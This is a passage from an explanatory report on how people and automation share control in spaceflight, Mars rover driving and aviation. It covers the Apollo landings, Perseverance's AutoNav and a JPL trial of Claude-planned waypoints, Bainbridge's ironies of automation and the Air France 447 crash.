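Ragsdale (2019), in *Apollo Lunar Landing GN&C Lessons Learned*, a memo on guidance, navigation and control, reports that simulations ruled out program 67 before Apollo 11 because it gave the pilot too much to do. All six commanders landed with program 66. Eppler found that none of them flew without the computer, although Penguin Random House's *Digital Apollo* page describes them as seizing control from it. The computer controlled the throttle, so the commander could look out of the window and decide where to go. Adjusting the throttle by hand as the craft grew lighter would have left little attention for the ground.

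### Apollo 11's alarms and boulders

On Apollo 11, Buzz Aldrin had just asked the computer to display the difference between the two altitudes when it raised an alarm, code 1202. The computer ran many jobs in order of priority, and the code meant that the queue was full. Eyles (2004), in *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer*, traces the overload to a problem with the connection to another radar, used for finding the mother ship. This problem took up about 13% of the computer's time and caused five alarms, each with a software restart.

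Don Eyles, who had written the landing software, was listening at MIT. "My mind screamed for an abort," Eyles (1989) recalled. Mission Control took only 16 seconds to decide that the landing could continue, because the flight director, Gene Kranz, had told the team before launch to study every alarm the computer could raise.

The alarms did not affect the automatic guidance, according to Ragsdale, but they took up the crew's attention. Neil Armstrong said afterwards that he and Aldrin had mostly been looking inside the cockpit and could not study the landing area until they were below about 600 metres. By then the craft was heading for a field of large boulders beside a crater 190 metres wide. Armstrong hoped to land short of it, saw that he could not, and took over at roughly 180 metres. He tipped the craft forward and flew on at more than 60 kilometres per hour while Aldrin read out altitude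 and speed. They landed with enough propellant for another 40 or 50 seconds.

Ragsdale thinks program 65 would probably have crashed the lander, because the computer's estimate of the craft's position was off by about four miles. Eppler thinks the only alternatives to Armstrong's takeover were a crash or an abort. But the crew may also have contributed to the error. After leaving the mother ship, Armstrong fired the thrusters to test the controls. The navigation program that measures acceleration was not yet running, so the computer did not register the change in speed from each firing. Ragsdale thinks other explanations, such as air left in the docking tunnel, are too weak to account for so large an error.

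### The other five landings

| Mission and commander | Changes of target in program 64 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 12, Pete Conrad | 7 | The computer aimed at the middle of a crater, as programmed, and Conrad flew around it |
| Apollo 14, Alan Shepard | 1 | Landed within 18 metres of the planned spot |
| Apollo 15, Dave Scott | 18 | Houston reported an error that the computer had already corrected, and Scott corrected it again |
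| Apollo 16, John Young | 12 | Young was tempted to let the computer land, then saw that it was heading into a 15-metre crater |
| Apollo 17, Gene Cernan | Fewer than 10 (estimate) | Little manoeuvring, with propellant left for nearly two more minutes |

Eppler stresses that every commander judged the computer's chosen spot unsatisfactory, but this is weaker evidence against automatic landing than it sounds. Conrad had picked the centre of the crater himself before the flight, assuming that the guidance would never be so accurate. Scott changed the target partly because people on the ground had misled him. The commanders had also trained for years to land by hand, and none of them ever let the automatic program finish a landing. The case for landing by hand rests mainly on the computer's inability to detect a boulder or a small crater. Apollo 16 is the clearest example, because Young trusted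 the computer and overruled it only because of what he could see.

On Apollo 14, people were more useful for repairs than for steering. Before the descent, controllers in Houston noticed that the abort switch was sending false signals, probably because of a loose scrap inside it. The computer checked for an abort signal four times a second and would have called off the landing automatically. The programmer Don Eyles had less than four hours to find a workaround. He changed the computer's record of the running program to "abort", so that the computer would not start an abort itself. Controllers radioed the commands to the co-pilot, Edgar Mitchell, who typed them in around the start of the engine burn.

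Minutes later the radar failed to detect the surface, and the crew was below 7,600 metres without the data that the rules required. Houston told them to switch the radar's circuit breaker off and on again, which fixed the problem. An automatic craft would have needed another way to reset its radar, which its designers would have had to think of beforehand.

### Soviet capsules, Buran and the Space Shuttle

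The first crewed Soviet and American capsules, Vostok and Mercury, began from the same ideas about the person's role, according to Ponomareva's *The Human Factor in Space Exploration* (1998). The programmes then diverged. On the first human spaceflight, in 1961, Yuri Gagarin needed a code from a sealed envelope to unlock the manual controls. *Technological Determinism Goes Aloft* recounts that American astronauts resisted automation as a threat to their profession, while the Soviet programme favoured it from the start, and that automation eventually became established in both programmes.

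Soviet engineers were proud of their automatic control systems. Boris Chertok, who led the design of these systems, contrasted the fully automatic docking of the Soyuz capsule with Apollo's reliance on its crew, according to Gerovitch, in *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*. Two uncrewed Soyuz craft had docked automatically in October 1967, almost two years before Apollo 11. But automatic systems still needed a backup. In 1965 the automatic system of Voskhod 2 failed before its return to Earth, and the two cosmonauts had to point the capsule and fire its engine themselves.

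The Soviet shuttle Buran went furthest toward full automation. On 15 November 1988 it circled the Earth twice with nobody aboard and landed itself on a runway in a strong crosswind. The money then ran out and Buran never flew in space again, but its one spaceflight proved that a winged spacecraft could land without a pilot.

The American Space Shuttle had an automatic landing system too, but in 135 flights no crew used it all the way to the ground. On the first flight, in 1981, Young switched to manual control at about 20 times the speed of sound because the craft had started to oscillate. On the third flight, which came closest to an automatic landing, the system flew the shuttle down to about 38 metres before the crew took over. According to Ragsdale, the takeover set off a severe pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's corrections come slightly too late and make the swings larger.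 The shuttle landed safely. On later flights the pilots took control much earlier, at the start of the final approach, which gave them time to get used to how the craft handled.

NASA eventually prepared for a shuttle to return without a crew. After the loss of Columbia and its crew of seven in 2003, shuttles carried a cable that would have let controllers on the ground lower the landing gear and operate other switches normally reserved for the crew. If a shuttle had been too damaged to carry people home, the astronauts would have stayed on the space station. NASA never had to use the cable.

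### A robot or astronauts for Hubble

Columbia's loss also led to an argument over the Hubble Space Telescope, which shuttle crews had serviced four times. In January 2004 NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, cancelled the last planned visit as too dangerous. NASA then studied sending a two-armed robot directed by operators on the ground. The choice was therefore between sending people to the telescope and having them work on it remotely.

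That December, a committee of the US National Academies, chaired by the physicist Louis Lanzerotti, reported that engineers were unlikely to have the robot ready before the telescope failed and recommended sending a shuttle crew instead. NASA dropped the robotic repair in 2005, and O'Keefe's successor, Michael Griffin, restored the shuttle mission the next year.

In May 2009 the astronauts installed two new instruments and repaired two others that were not designed to be opened in space. When a stripped screw kept them from removing a handrail that was in the way, Mike Massimino broke the rail off by hand. A remotely operated arm might have done this too, but its planners would have had to decide that pulling hard was safe. The committee objected to the robot mainly because it would come too late, an argument that applies to the technology of 2004 rather than to robots in general.

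Mindell has questioned the assumption behind such missions. He said in 2015 that human spaceflight is "founded on the premise that remote presence is not real presence", and he doubted that anyone under 40 believed this premise. But he was discussing exploring Mars, which is less urgent than repairing Hubble was, because the telescope's batteries and gyroscopes were wearing out.

### Docking with and without a pilot

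Automatic docking is now routine. SpaceX's Crew Dragon, which first carried astronauts in May 2020, flies itself to the International Space Station while its crew and ground controllers watch and can stop it. On that first flight with astronauts, Doug Hurley tried the manual controls during the approach, then returned the capsule to automatic control for the docking.

Manual control can also fail. In June 1997 a cosmonaut aboard the Russian station Mir was testing a system for steering cargo ships by remote control, judging distance and speed from a television picture. The ship came in too fast, hit the station and punctured one of its modules. The automatic system, which the test bypassed, had docked such ships many times.

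Boeing's Starliner is the best recent argument for having a pilot aboard. Its first test flight, in December 2019, carried no crew. The spacecraft's clock was wrong by 11 hours, so it fired its thrusters at the wrong time. Controllers could not get commands through quickly enough, and it used so much propellant that it could not reach the International Space Station. On 6 June 2024, five of Starliner's 28 manoeuvring thrusters failed as it approached the station with two astronauts aboard. The commander, Butch Wilmore, took manual control and held the craft steady while controllers restarted the thrusters. Four of the five worked again, and the automatic system completed the docking.

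Because engineers could not be sure that the thrusters would keep working, NASA brought Starliner home empty that September, and it landed safely under automatic control. A pilot had improved the odds of docking, but with nobody aboard for the return, another failure would not endanger a crew.

NASA still wants its crews to be able to fly spacecraft by hand. Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 and took four astronauts around the Moon. The plan was for the crew to steer the Orion capsule by hand towards the rocket's spent upper stage in Earth orbit and then back away, to learn how Orion handled before anyone had to dock it. The pilot, Victor Glover, did fly Orion by hand and afterwards thanked NASA for its trust, Space.com reported in *Artemis II pilot thanks NASA for letting him fly Orion by hand*. According to *Artemis II in pictures* (Cutmore, 2026), the next steps are docking tests with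 commercial landers in Earth orbit in 2027 and a crewed landing in 2028 at the earliest.

### Moon landers with nobody aboard

Five of NASA's seven uncrewed Surveyor spacecraft landed successfully on the Moon between 1966 and 1968, before the first Apollo landing. Controllers on Earth can follow a lunar landing, but the descent is too quick for them to steer, and the much longer signal delay makes steering a Mars landing from Earth impossible. A lander is therefore close to fully autonomous in its last minutes, however much people have done to prepare it.

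Some recent failures resemble problems that Apollo crews handled. In April 2023 a lander built by the Japanese company ispace passed over the rim of a crater, and its radar altitude reading jumped by about 3 kilometres. The software rejected the reading as a fault and kept using its own estimate. The lander slowed as if it were near the ground while still about 5 kilometres up, and fell when its fuel ran out. On Apollo 17, the difference between the radar and the computer also jumped as the craft crossed mountains. Cernan had studied the route and expected the jump, and Eppler quotes him as finding it "a comfortable feeling". The ispace engineers could have allowed for the crater too, but they had changed the landing site late in the project and their simulations did not cover the new terrain well enough.

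Human help does not always save a lander. A motion sensor on the Israeli lander Beresheet failed during its descent in April 2019. A command meant to restore the sensor set off a chain of events that shut down the main engine, and the craft crashed.

India's Chandrayaan-2 lander crashed on the Moon in 2019. Its engines produced slightly more thrust than planned, and the software could not correct the growing errors fast enough. In the years before the next attempt, engineers gave Chandrayaan-3 more fuel, a much larger landing area and software that could tolerate bigger errors. It landed autonomously in August 2023.

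Landers can now also do some of what Armstrong did. In December 2013 China's Chang'e 3 hovered about 100 metres above the surface, scanned the ground with a laser and moved to a smoother spot. Three more Chinese landers had landed successfully by June 2024. In March 2025 Blue Ghost, built by the American company Firefly Aerospace, changed course twice to avoid hazards and landed upright. These flights remove the strongest reason for having a commander at the window, which was that the Apollo computer could not detect hazards on the ground.

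Computers do less to replace the people who fix faults during a mission, like those who repaired Apollo 14. Before the American lander Odysseus descended to the Moon in February 2024, its controllers discovered that its laser rangefinders would not work because someone had left a safety switch on before launch. They kept the craft in orbit for two more hours and wrote new software to take readings from an experimental NASA instrument instead. The patch omitted one setting, so the computer never used those readings. Odysseus came down too fast, broke a leg and tipped over, though it could still send data to Earth.

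## Mars rovers and the radio delay

Mars is on average about 225 million kilometres from Earth, according to *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California. A radio signal takes about 12.5 minutes to travel that far, so nobody on Earth can steer a vehicle on Mars in real time. Mars ought therefore to be the strongest case for machines that work without people. JPL operates Perseverance, a car-sized, six-wheeled rover that landed in February 2021 to look for signs of ancient life and collect rock samples.

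Maimone, Verma and colleagues, in *Roving on the Edge*, put the rover's average speed at about 93 metres an hour when it navigates for itself. If a person tried to steer it from Earth, it would cover this distance between photographing a rock and receiving an order to avoid it:

2 × 12.5 minutes × 93 metres ÷ 60 minutes ≈ 39 metres

In December 2025, when Mars was 362 million kilometres away, a rover that kept driving while it waited for a reply from Earth would have covered about 62 metres, even if the operator had replied instantly. The rover could instead stop after every metre and wait for approval, but at Mars's average distance it would then advance little more than two metres an hour. Even that rate assumes constant contact with Earth, and operators usually send new instructions no more than once a day.

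Landing has to be automatic because the descent takes about seven minutes, and at Mars's average distance a radio signal takes longer than that to reach Earth. Verma, Maimone and colleagues, in *Results from the First Year and a Half of Mars 2020*, describe how Perseverance's landing system chose a safe spot several kilometres from the ancient river delta that scientists most wanted to visit. The rover later had to drive five kilometres to reach the delta.

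Driving is different because a rover can stop and wait. The radio delay rules out steering by joystick, but people have time to plan each drive. Parking is the rover's minimal risk condition, and it can stay parked for weeks. Perseverance did not move for about a month around the start of 2026 because Mars was behind the Sun, which made sending commands risky, according to IFLScience's *Perseverance Has Completed a Marathon on Mars*. In January 2025, wildfires near Los Angeles closed JPL, and rover operations stopped for twelve days.

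### One planning cycle

Planning begins with the pictures and data that the rover sends after its last drive. The rover takes a panorama where it stops, and mapping experts on Earth compare this with orbiter pictures to work out exactly where the rover is. Until 2026 this was the only way to get an exact position, and it could take a day or more.

The team then holds a kickoff meeting. NASA assigns one person to take notes all day so the next day's planners know what happened and why. Scientists propose rocks to study, and engineers check that the rover can park within reach of each one and touch it safely with its arm.

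People called rover planners draw the route on a screen. They place waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and mark zones that the rover must stay inside or keep out of. *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2023) explains that the rover's navigation software can judge only the shape of the ground. Planners therefore have to mark possible sand traps themselves, along with sample tubes and anything scientists want to leave undisturbed. A program turns the drawing into commands, which planners for earlier rovers had to write and maintain directly.

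Engineers check the commands in a simulation, then send them through the Deep Space Network, NASA's system of large radio antennas. On nearly every sol, or Martian day, the rover carries out hundreds or thousands of commands from the robotics team. Nobody watches a drive live, but the software checks for dozens of possible faults eight times a second and stops the rover if, for example, it tilts too far. When the rover navigates for itself, the drive normally ends at a time the planners set to leave room for other work.

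Engineers then review the drive using only some of its images. A 200-metre drive produces more than 250 megabytes of images, so they usually request one pair in five, plus the last five pairs. In the first 562 sols, 148 of 169 drives succeeded and 15 ended with an unexpected fault. The others never started, for reasons unrelated to driving.

One of those faults shows how the review lets people decide how much risk to take after the software detects slip and stops the rover. On sol 548, the rover stopped on a sand ripple it had crossed four months earlier, because its wheel slip had reached 65.5%, above the 60% limit. One wheel had already reached the crest, so the planners raised the limit and tried again. The rover moved forward but stopped again because its average slip was too high. The planners changed all the slip limits for the third attempt, on sol 555, and the rover got across.

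Driving a Mars rover is supervisory control with a long interval between orders. Nobody can monitor or help the rover during a drive, so by this report's definition it is fully autonomous for a few hours, like an underwater glider between surfacings. The interval can be longer, as in April 2022, when Perseverance drove 699.9 metres over three sols without human review.

### Visual odometry and AutoNav

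A rover can't measure its progress by counting wheel turns, because wheels slip. At 65.5% slip, a metre of wheel movement carries the rover forward about 35 centimetres. Visual odometry tracks rocks and other features from one picture to the next and calculates how far the rover has moved. Perseverance has used it for more than 99% of its driving.

AutoNav, the software for avoiding hazards, builds on this. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020) describes the version on Perseverance, also called ENav, and Robotics Center's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026) gives the number of paths it considers. It repeats four steps:

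1. Two cameras photograph the ground ahead. The computer works out distances from the differences between the two pictures and adds them to a height map.
2. The software compares about 1,700 possible paths, typically within six metres of the rover, and ranks them by travel time, roughness and other factors.
3. It checks the best few for collisions, including whether the ground would touch the rover's belly. This check takes the most computing, so the software does not run it on every path.
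4. The rover follows the best path that passes, while the computer processes new pictures.

The collision check also allows for slip. The software draws a box around every place where a wheel might end up after about a metre of driving, and a larger box where it expects more slip. If no path is safe, the rover stops and reports that it could not find one.

Earlier rovers did much the same, but they had to stop to do it. Sojourner, which landed in 1997, stopped every 13 centimetres, according to JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA’s Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* (2023). Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in 2004, could drive up to half a metre between stops, but each stop took about two minutes, limiting them to about 15 metres an hour. *Neural Radiance Maps for Extraterrestrial Navigation and Path Planning* (2026) attributes the change on Perseverance to doing the steps in parallel.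 The rover has a second computer for processing images, so it can usually keep moving.

In 2023 Perseverance drove itself through a boulder field about half a kilometre wide. It drove 759 metres to cover a straight-line distance of 520 metres, largely to get around rocks that did not show in the orbiter's pictures. The crossing took six sols of driving. Tyler Del Sesto, who worked on AutoNav, estimated that Curiosity, the NASA rover that landed in 2012, would have needed 12 more sols.

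### What "90 percent autonomous" counts

Maimone and colleagues write that Perseverance has done over 90% of its driving autonomously, but in their table AutoNav, the mode in which the rover steers around hazards, accounts for 75.28% of the distance through December 2025. Another 23.42% was "unguarded": the rover followed the path sent from Earth and ignored any hazards its software detected.

The definition behind the 90% appears in an earlier paper by the same team. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) counts three kinds of driving as autonomous: AutoNav; "guarded" driving, in which the rover follows a human's path but stops if it detects a hazard; and unguarded driving in which the rover maps the ground but does not use the map to choose its path or to stop. By September 2024 their shares were 75.08%, 0.61% and 15.31%,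 for a total of 91%.

| Share of distance driven | To October 2022 | To September 2024 | To December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoNav steers around hazards | 75.6% | 75.1% | 75.3% |
| Human's path, rover stops at hazards | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Human's path, unguarded | 23.4% | 24.5% | 23.4% |
| Part of the unguarded share with mapping | 11.4% | 15.3% | Not listed |
| Published "autonomous" share | 88% | Over 90% | Over 90% |

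For the total to reach 90% in December 2025 by the same definition, at least 14 of the 23.4 percentage points of unguarded driving must have included mapping. The paper on the first year and a half calls this total "autonomously evaluated drive distance", which is a better name. A journal article quoted in IFLScience's *NASA Releases Video of Perseverance Rover’s Record-Breaking Drive on Mars* similarly says that about 90% of the driving "used ENav to evaluate the terrain". But Hiro Ono, the article's lead author, said more simply that over 90% of the journey "relied on autonomous driving", according to Futurism's *NASA Now Letting Mars Rover Drive Autonomously*. The rover could change its own route in 75% of its driving, and that share has hardly changed in three years.

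These are also shares of the distance the rover was commanded to drive, which was 42.3 kilometres by December 2025. It had officially driven just under 40 kilometres.

The share of driving done with AutoNav also depends on where people send the rover. In early 2022, planners could send Perseverance to the delta through a field of sand ripples or by a longer route around the north side. They expected driving through the sand without AutoNav to be four times slower than driving the longer route with it, so they chose the longer route. The rover covered five kilometres in 31 sols, 94.8% of it with AutoNav.

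Even 75% is far more than the share for Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity, which used AutoNav for less than 7% of their driving. Perseverance drove 4.8 kilometres with AutoNav in that one month, more than four times as far as Curiosity had driven with it in nearly ten years. China's Zhurong, which landed in 2021, drove more than 40% of its first kilometre or so autonomously, but never more than about 15 metres of that in one sol.

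The radio delay was much the same for all these rovers, so it cannot explain why Perseverance uses AutoNav so much more. On the earlier NASA rovers, autonomous driving could be 4 to 10 times slower than following a path planned by people. Planners therefore used it mostly to add distance at the end of a drive, once the rover was past the ground they could see in its pictures. On Curiosity, wheel damage and scientific priorities also limited its use. Perseverance's faster computers let it drive autonomously about as fast as it can follow a planned path, and planners often choose this option. For the two decades before that, people planned the paths for most driving on Mars, despite the delay.

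### When AutoNav needs help

On 20 March 2024 Perseverance entered ground that was too rocky and steep for AutoNav's settings. For two months planners sent it only over ground they could see was safe. Those drives averaged 43 metres a sol, compared with about 130 for drives with AutoNav.

Some of AutoNav's apparent inability to find a route came from the cautious limits its engineers had set. It could not plan a path over ground steeper than 16 degrees, a limit based on a test rover's worst performance in pure sand. A group of planners, analysts and software developers raised the limit to 20 degrees, then to 24 after thousands of simulated drives. They also reduced the required clearance under the rover's belly from 25 centimetres to 20. With the new settings, AutoNav could climb towards the crater rim.

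Problems with loose ground are harder to fix by changing the rover's settings. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) points out that slip and soft soil can make ground difficult to cross even when its shape looks safe. In autumn 2024, Perseverance started up a hill of 15 to 20 degrees that planners had expected to be easy. Its wheels had so little grip that many drives ended early. The planners saw rocks showing through the surface on the northern side and thought it might be less slippery there. They got the rover there by driving across the slope, sometimes backwards, and it then reached the top.

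A few weeks later, visual odometry, which needs features to track, failed 34 times on one bland 75-metre stretch. That was 42% of all its failures in almost five years on Mars, and the standard fault protection cut two drives short. For the third drive, on 3 December 2024, planners replaced this protection with a looser rule that required visual odometry to succeed only once every 20 metres. By its design specifications, the rover could still free itself after 20 metres of driving without making progress, and the ground had proved firm. The failures continued for the first 26 metres, until the rover reached ground with more detail.

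As with Sentry's faults in the deep sea, people could help because they had information from outside the part that was failing. They also had far more time to use it, because the rover stood still between drives and nothing got worse while they looked at the pictures and read the specifications.

Operating one rover that moves for a few hours a day takes a large staff. The robotic operations team has had up to 60 engineers, who operate the arm, the drill and the sampling system as well as driving the rover. They are not all on duty at once, and in 2022 most also had other jobs, so 60 to one is not a supervision ratio in the usual sense.

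Maimone and colleagues report that 25 members of the team, or 53.2%, left between September 2024 and December 2025, and that JPL could replace only 40% of them because of budget cuts. These figures imply that the team shrank from about 47 people to about 32. The rover set its record for a single day's driving during the same period, so the work can evidently continue with fewer people. But tests of new driving software were late, partly because of the staff shortage, and the engineers kept some features switched off in the meantime.

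### Routes planned by Claude

In December 2025 JPL tried using Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, for one of the planners' tasks, setting waypoints. Perseverance drove 210 metres along Claude's waypoints on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

Claude worked from orbital images, data on the slope of the ground, and information from JPL engineers' years of driving the rover. It identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then built a path from ten-metre segments, criticised its draft and revised it. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that Claude wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, the language planners use. The engineers ran the commands through the simulation they use for ordinary drives, which checked more than 500,000 variables, including the rover's expected positions.

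Claude drafted the route "without the input of human route planners", as JPL puts it, and Anthropic says that engineers then reviewed the draft and made minor changes. In one narrow corridor, ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly, and the planners divided the route there more precisely. Given Anthropic's account, JPL's statement that the AI used the same images and data as human planners seems too strong.

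Claude took over the job of setting waypoints from people, which is done on Earth before the drive. The rover gained no new abilities, and its own software still chose the detailed path on Mars. Since people could change or reject the plan, the experiment was close to level 5 on Sheridan's ten-level scale, where the computer's suggestion needs human approval.

According to Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the result, JPL's engineers estimate that using Claude this way will halve the time it takes to plan a route. Two drives are too few to test that estimate, or to show how often Claude would miss a serious hazard and whether planners would still catch it after reviewing a hundred good routes. If the estimate is right, the time saved would help a team that had just lost so many people.

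### Global localization and the distance record

Visual odometry makes tiny errors that add up, so on a long drive the rover's estimate of its position can be wrong by as much as 35 metres. The software tracks this uncertainty and enlarges the keep-out zones to allow for it, until every path looks too dangerous and the rover stops. It then had to wait for people to work out where it was. "Humans have to tell it, 'You're not lost, you're safe. Keep going,'" said Vandi Verma, the mission's chief engineer for robotic operations, in JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026).

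Software can now correct a rover's position on Mars, as Sentry's operators do for their vehicle when they send it a correction by sound. In a method called global localization, the rover takes a panorama, converts it into a view from above and matches this with an orbital map stored on board. This takes about two minutes and locates the rover to within about 25 centimetres. When engineers tested the method on data from 264 earlier stops, it found the right position every time.

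The calculation runs on a phone processor that the rover carried to communicate with Ingenuity, a small helicopter. The processor is much faster than the rover's main computers but was not built to withstand radiation, and some of its memory has become unreliable. Engineers wrote software to avoid the bad memory, and the rover accepts a position only if two runs agree to within about 10 centimetres. When the method first ran in regular operations, on 2 February 2026, the first attempt failed with a memory error, the next two agreed, and the rover accepted the result. A second use, on 16 February, also worked.

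JPL says Perseverance can now drive "potentially unlimited distances without calling home". In practice, the distance depends on the maps that people upload. The February map covered about a square kilometre. Planners still choose the destination and mark sandy areas. But the rover no longer has to stop for a day because its position is uncertain, which removes one of the most common reasons it needed people during a long drive.

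On 11 October 2026 Perseverance set the record for the longest distance driven on another world (NASA, 2026). It had covered 45.22 kilometres in five and a half years, according to collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026). The previous record holder, Opportunity, took almost 15 years to drive 45.16 kilometres.

Perseverance made its longest single-day drive on 19 June 2025, covering 411.7 metres in 4 hours and 24 minutes, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025). AutoNav controlled the rover for 98% of the distance, but the human team helped make such a long drive possible. They scheduled the start for as soon as the motors were warm enough and used the tilt of the ground to work out how late the rover could drive before sunlight shone into its cameras. Mark Maimone, the team's deputy chief, quoted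 by collectSPACE, sees glare as the next limit to overcome, because a rover driving towards the Sun has to park by mid-afternoon.

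## Pilots who watch automation and must take over

A Mars rover can stop while its planners work out what went wrong, but an airliner has to keep flying. When its automation disengages, the pilots must take control within seconds, sometimes after hours of only watching. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why people tend to do this badly. The paper is mainly about industrial plants but includes some examples from the cockpit.

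### The ironies of automation

The argument has seven premises:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.
2. A takeover usually comes when something is already wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual and less other work.
3. Manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new setting, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing back and forth. After enough time spent watching, the expert controls like a beginner and can't easily tell a fault in the plant from a clumsy correction.
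4. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also depends on use. Operators in 1983 had learned it by running plants by hand, but their successors would not have that experience.
5. A good decision requires an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to build one, and a sudden takeover leaves no time for this.
6. Nobody can watch effectively for a rare event for more than about half an hour. An alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails.
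7. The owners installed the computer because it makes decisions better than the operator, who therefore can't check each decision as the computer makes it.

Bainbridge concluded that the operator's contribution may become more crucial as automation advances. The most reliable systems may also need the most spending on training, because their operators get little practice.

The argument applies less to machines that can stop safely. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap. Sentry does roughly this when it surfaces, as does Perseverance when it parks. Only an automatic response is fast enough for failures that develop within a few seconds. Aircraft are a harder case because they cannot shut down in the air, and many of their faults leave a person just enough time to act.

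### Experiments on attention and skill

The half-hour limit comes from experiments that the psychologist Norman Mackworth began during the Second World War, when radar operators were missing signals. Volunteers watched a pointer move in small steps around a blank dial and reported its occasional double steps. They missed about 15% of these in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. Bainbridge's word "impossible" is too strong, because the volunteers still caught most of the signals. But a supervisor who misses one failure in four is a poor safeguard in a cockpit or a self-driving test car.

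People monitor automation less well when they have other tasks. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people without flying experience steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while automation monitored the engines. They noticed only about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant, but about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. People whose only task was to monitor the engines noticed nearly all the failures. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises later research as showing that people give less attention to whatever the automation is handling.

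In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots fly a simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. A second pilot carried out their orders but did not offer advice. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilot being tested whether they were thinking about the flight.

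The sixteen pilots' ability to steer and read the instruments was mostly intact, even though only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, which displays the steering commands a pilot should follow, switched off. They had more trouble navigating without the flight computer. Seven misjudged when to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and only one made no mistakes. Stephen Casner, the lead author, told Inside Science that pilots have to build a mental picture, "rely on it, and update it".

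The researchers also blocked the simulated airspeed sensors without warning. Fifteen of the sixteen pilots slowed down until the stall warning shook the control column. Eight pilots got at most two warnings before they solved the problem, but the other eight got four to thirteen.

Pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time on autopilot, compared with 7% when they flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more also got more stall warnings (a correlation of 0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had stopped following the flight closely whenever the automation was on, and that their skills had faded as a result. That is plausible, but the study didn't measure the same pilots earlier or compare them with pilots who had flown without automation, so the pilots who daydreamed might have been worse at diagnosis from the start.

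Pilots' skill at steering by hand can fade too. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand, without a flight director. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did.

Recent papers apply these findings beyond aviation. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) uses the "lumberjack analogy" (the taller the tree, the harder it falls) to describe how more automation improves routine work but makes people much worse at responding to failures. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that people who hand tasks to AI agents may never learn the skills needed to check the results. This warning resembles Bainbridge's worry about the second generation of operators, and Air France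 447 gives it some support.

### The last minutes of Air France 447

Air France 447, an Airbus A330, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people aboard. Untethered vehicles operated by WHOI found the wreck in April 2011. BEA, the French authority that investigates aviation accidents, based its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) on the plane's recorders. Times below are in UTC.

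At 2:02 the captain left the cockpit to rest. The copilot in the right seat, who was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours, was the pilot flying. The copilot in the left seat was 37 and had 6,547 hours. The autopilot was holding the aircraft at 35,000 feet. Around 2:08 the copilots turned 12 degrees left, probably to avoid bad weather they had seen on the radar.

Ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, which measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. The airspeed readings no longer agreed, and at 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The flight computers normally stop a pilot from raising the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, so far that the wing stalls and loses lift. Without reliable airspeed readings, the computers switched to a mode that lacks this protection.

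The pilot flying said, "I have the controls," and corrected a roll to the right, but also pulled the nose up. A stall warning sounded twice, briefly. Both copilots noticed they had lost their speed readings. The copilot in the left seat read out fault messages, then saw that they were climbing and told the other several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose somewhat, but not enough to stop the climb, and the aircraft kept losing speed.

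At 2:10:51 the stall warning came on again and sounded for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned a stall. The left speed display had been correct for about 15 seconds when the warning began. The pilot flying selected full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall.

At 2:11:42, the captain returned. The aircraft was back at about 35,000 feet and falling at 10,000 feet a minute. The measured airspeed was so low that the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings, which silenced the stall warning. Later, when the pilot flying lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning returned. At least twice, the pilot then pulled up and the warning stopped.

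The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing everyone aboard. Its nose was 16 degrees up, and it was falling about as fast as it was moving forward. The autopilot had disconnected 4 minutes and 23 seconds earlier.

### Automation, training and cockpit design

The automation suddenly handed control to the pilots at high altitude and in turbulence, and removed its stall protection at the same moment. But the automation did not start the climb. BEA simulated the first 50 seconds and found that without the pilot's inputs, the aircraft would have rolled slowly to the left with little change in pitch or height. The reduced control mode did help to hide the stall because, unlike a conventional aircraft, the A330 did not require the pilot to pull harder and harder to hold the nose up as the speed fell.

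Training had left both copilots unprepared. Neither had practised flying by hand or using the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. They had practised stalls at around 10,000 feet, where they expected the warning and had more margin for error. Their airspeed exercise had included none of the many fault messages that the real failure produced. The copilots had therefore never learned the skill, rather than lost it, as Bainbridge had predicted for later generations of operators. In the 30 days before the accident, the pilot flying had flown 61 hours but made only one landing.

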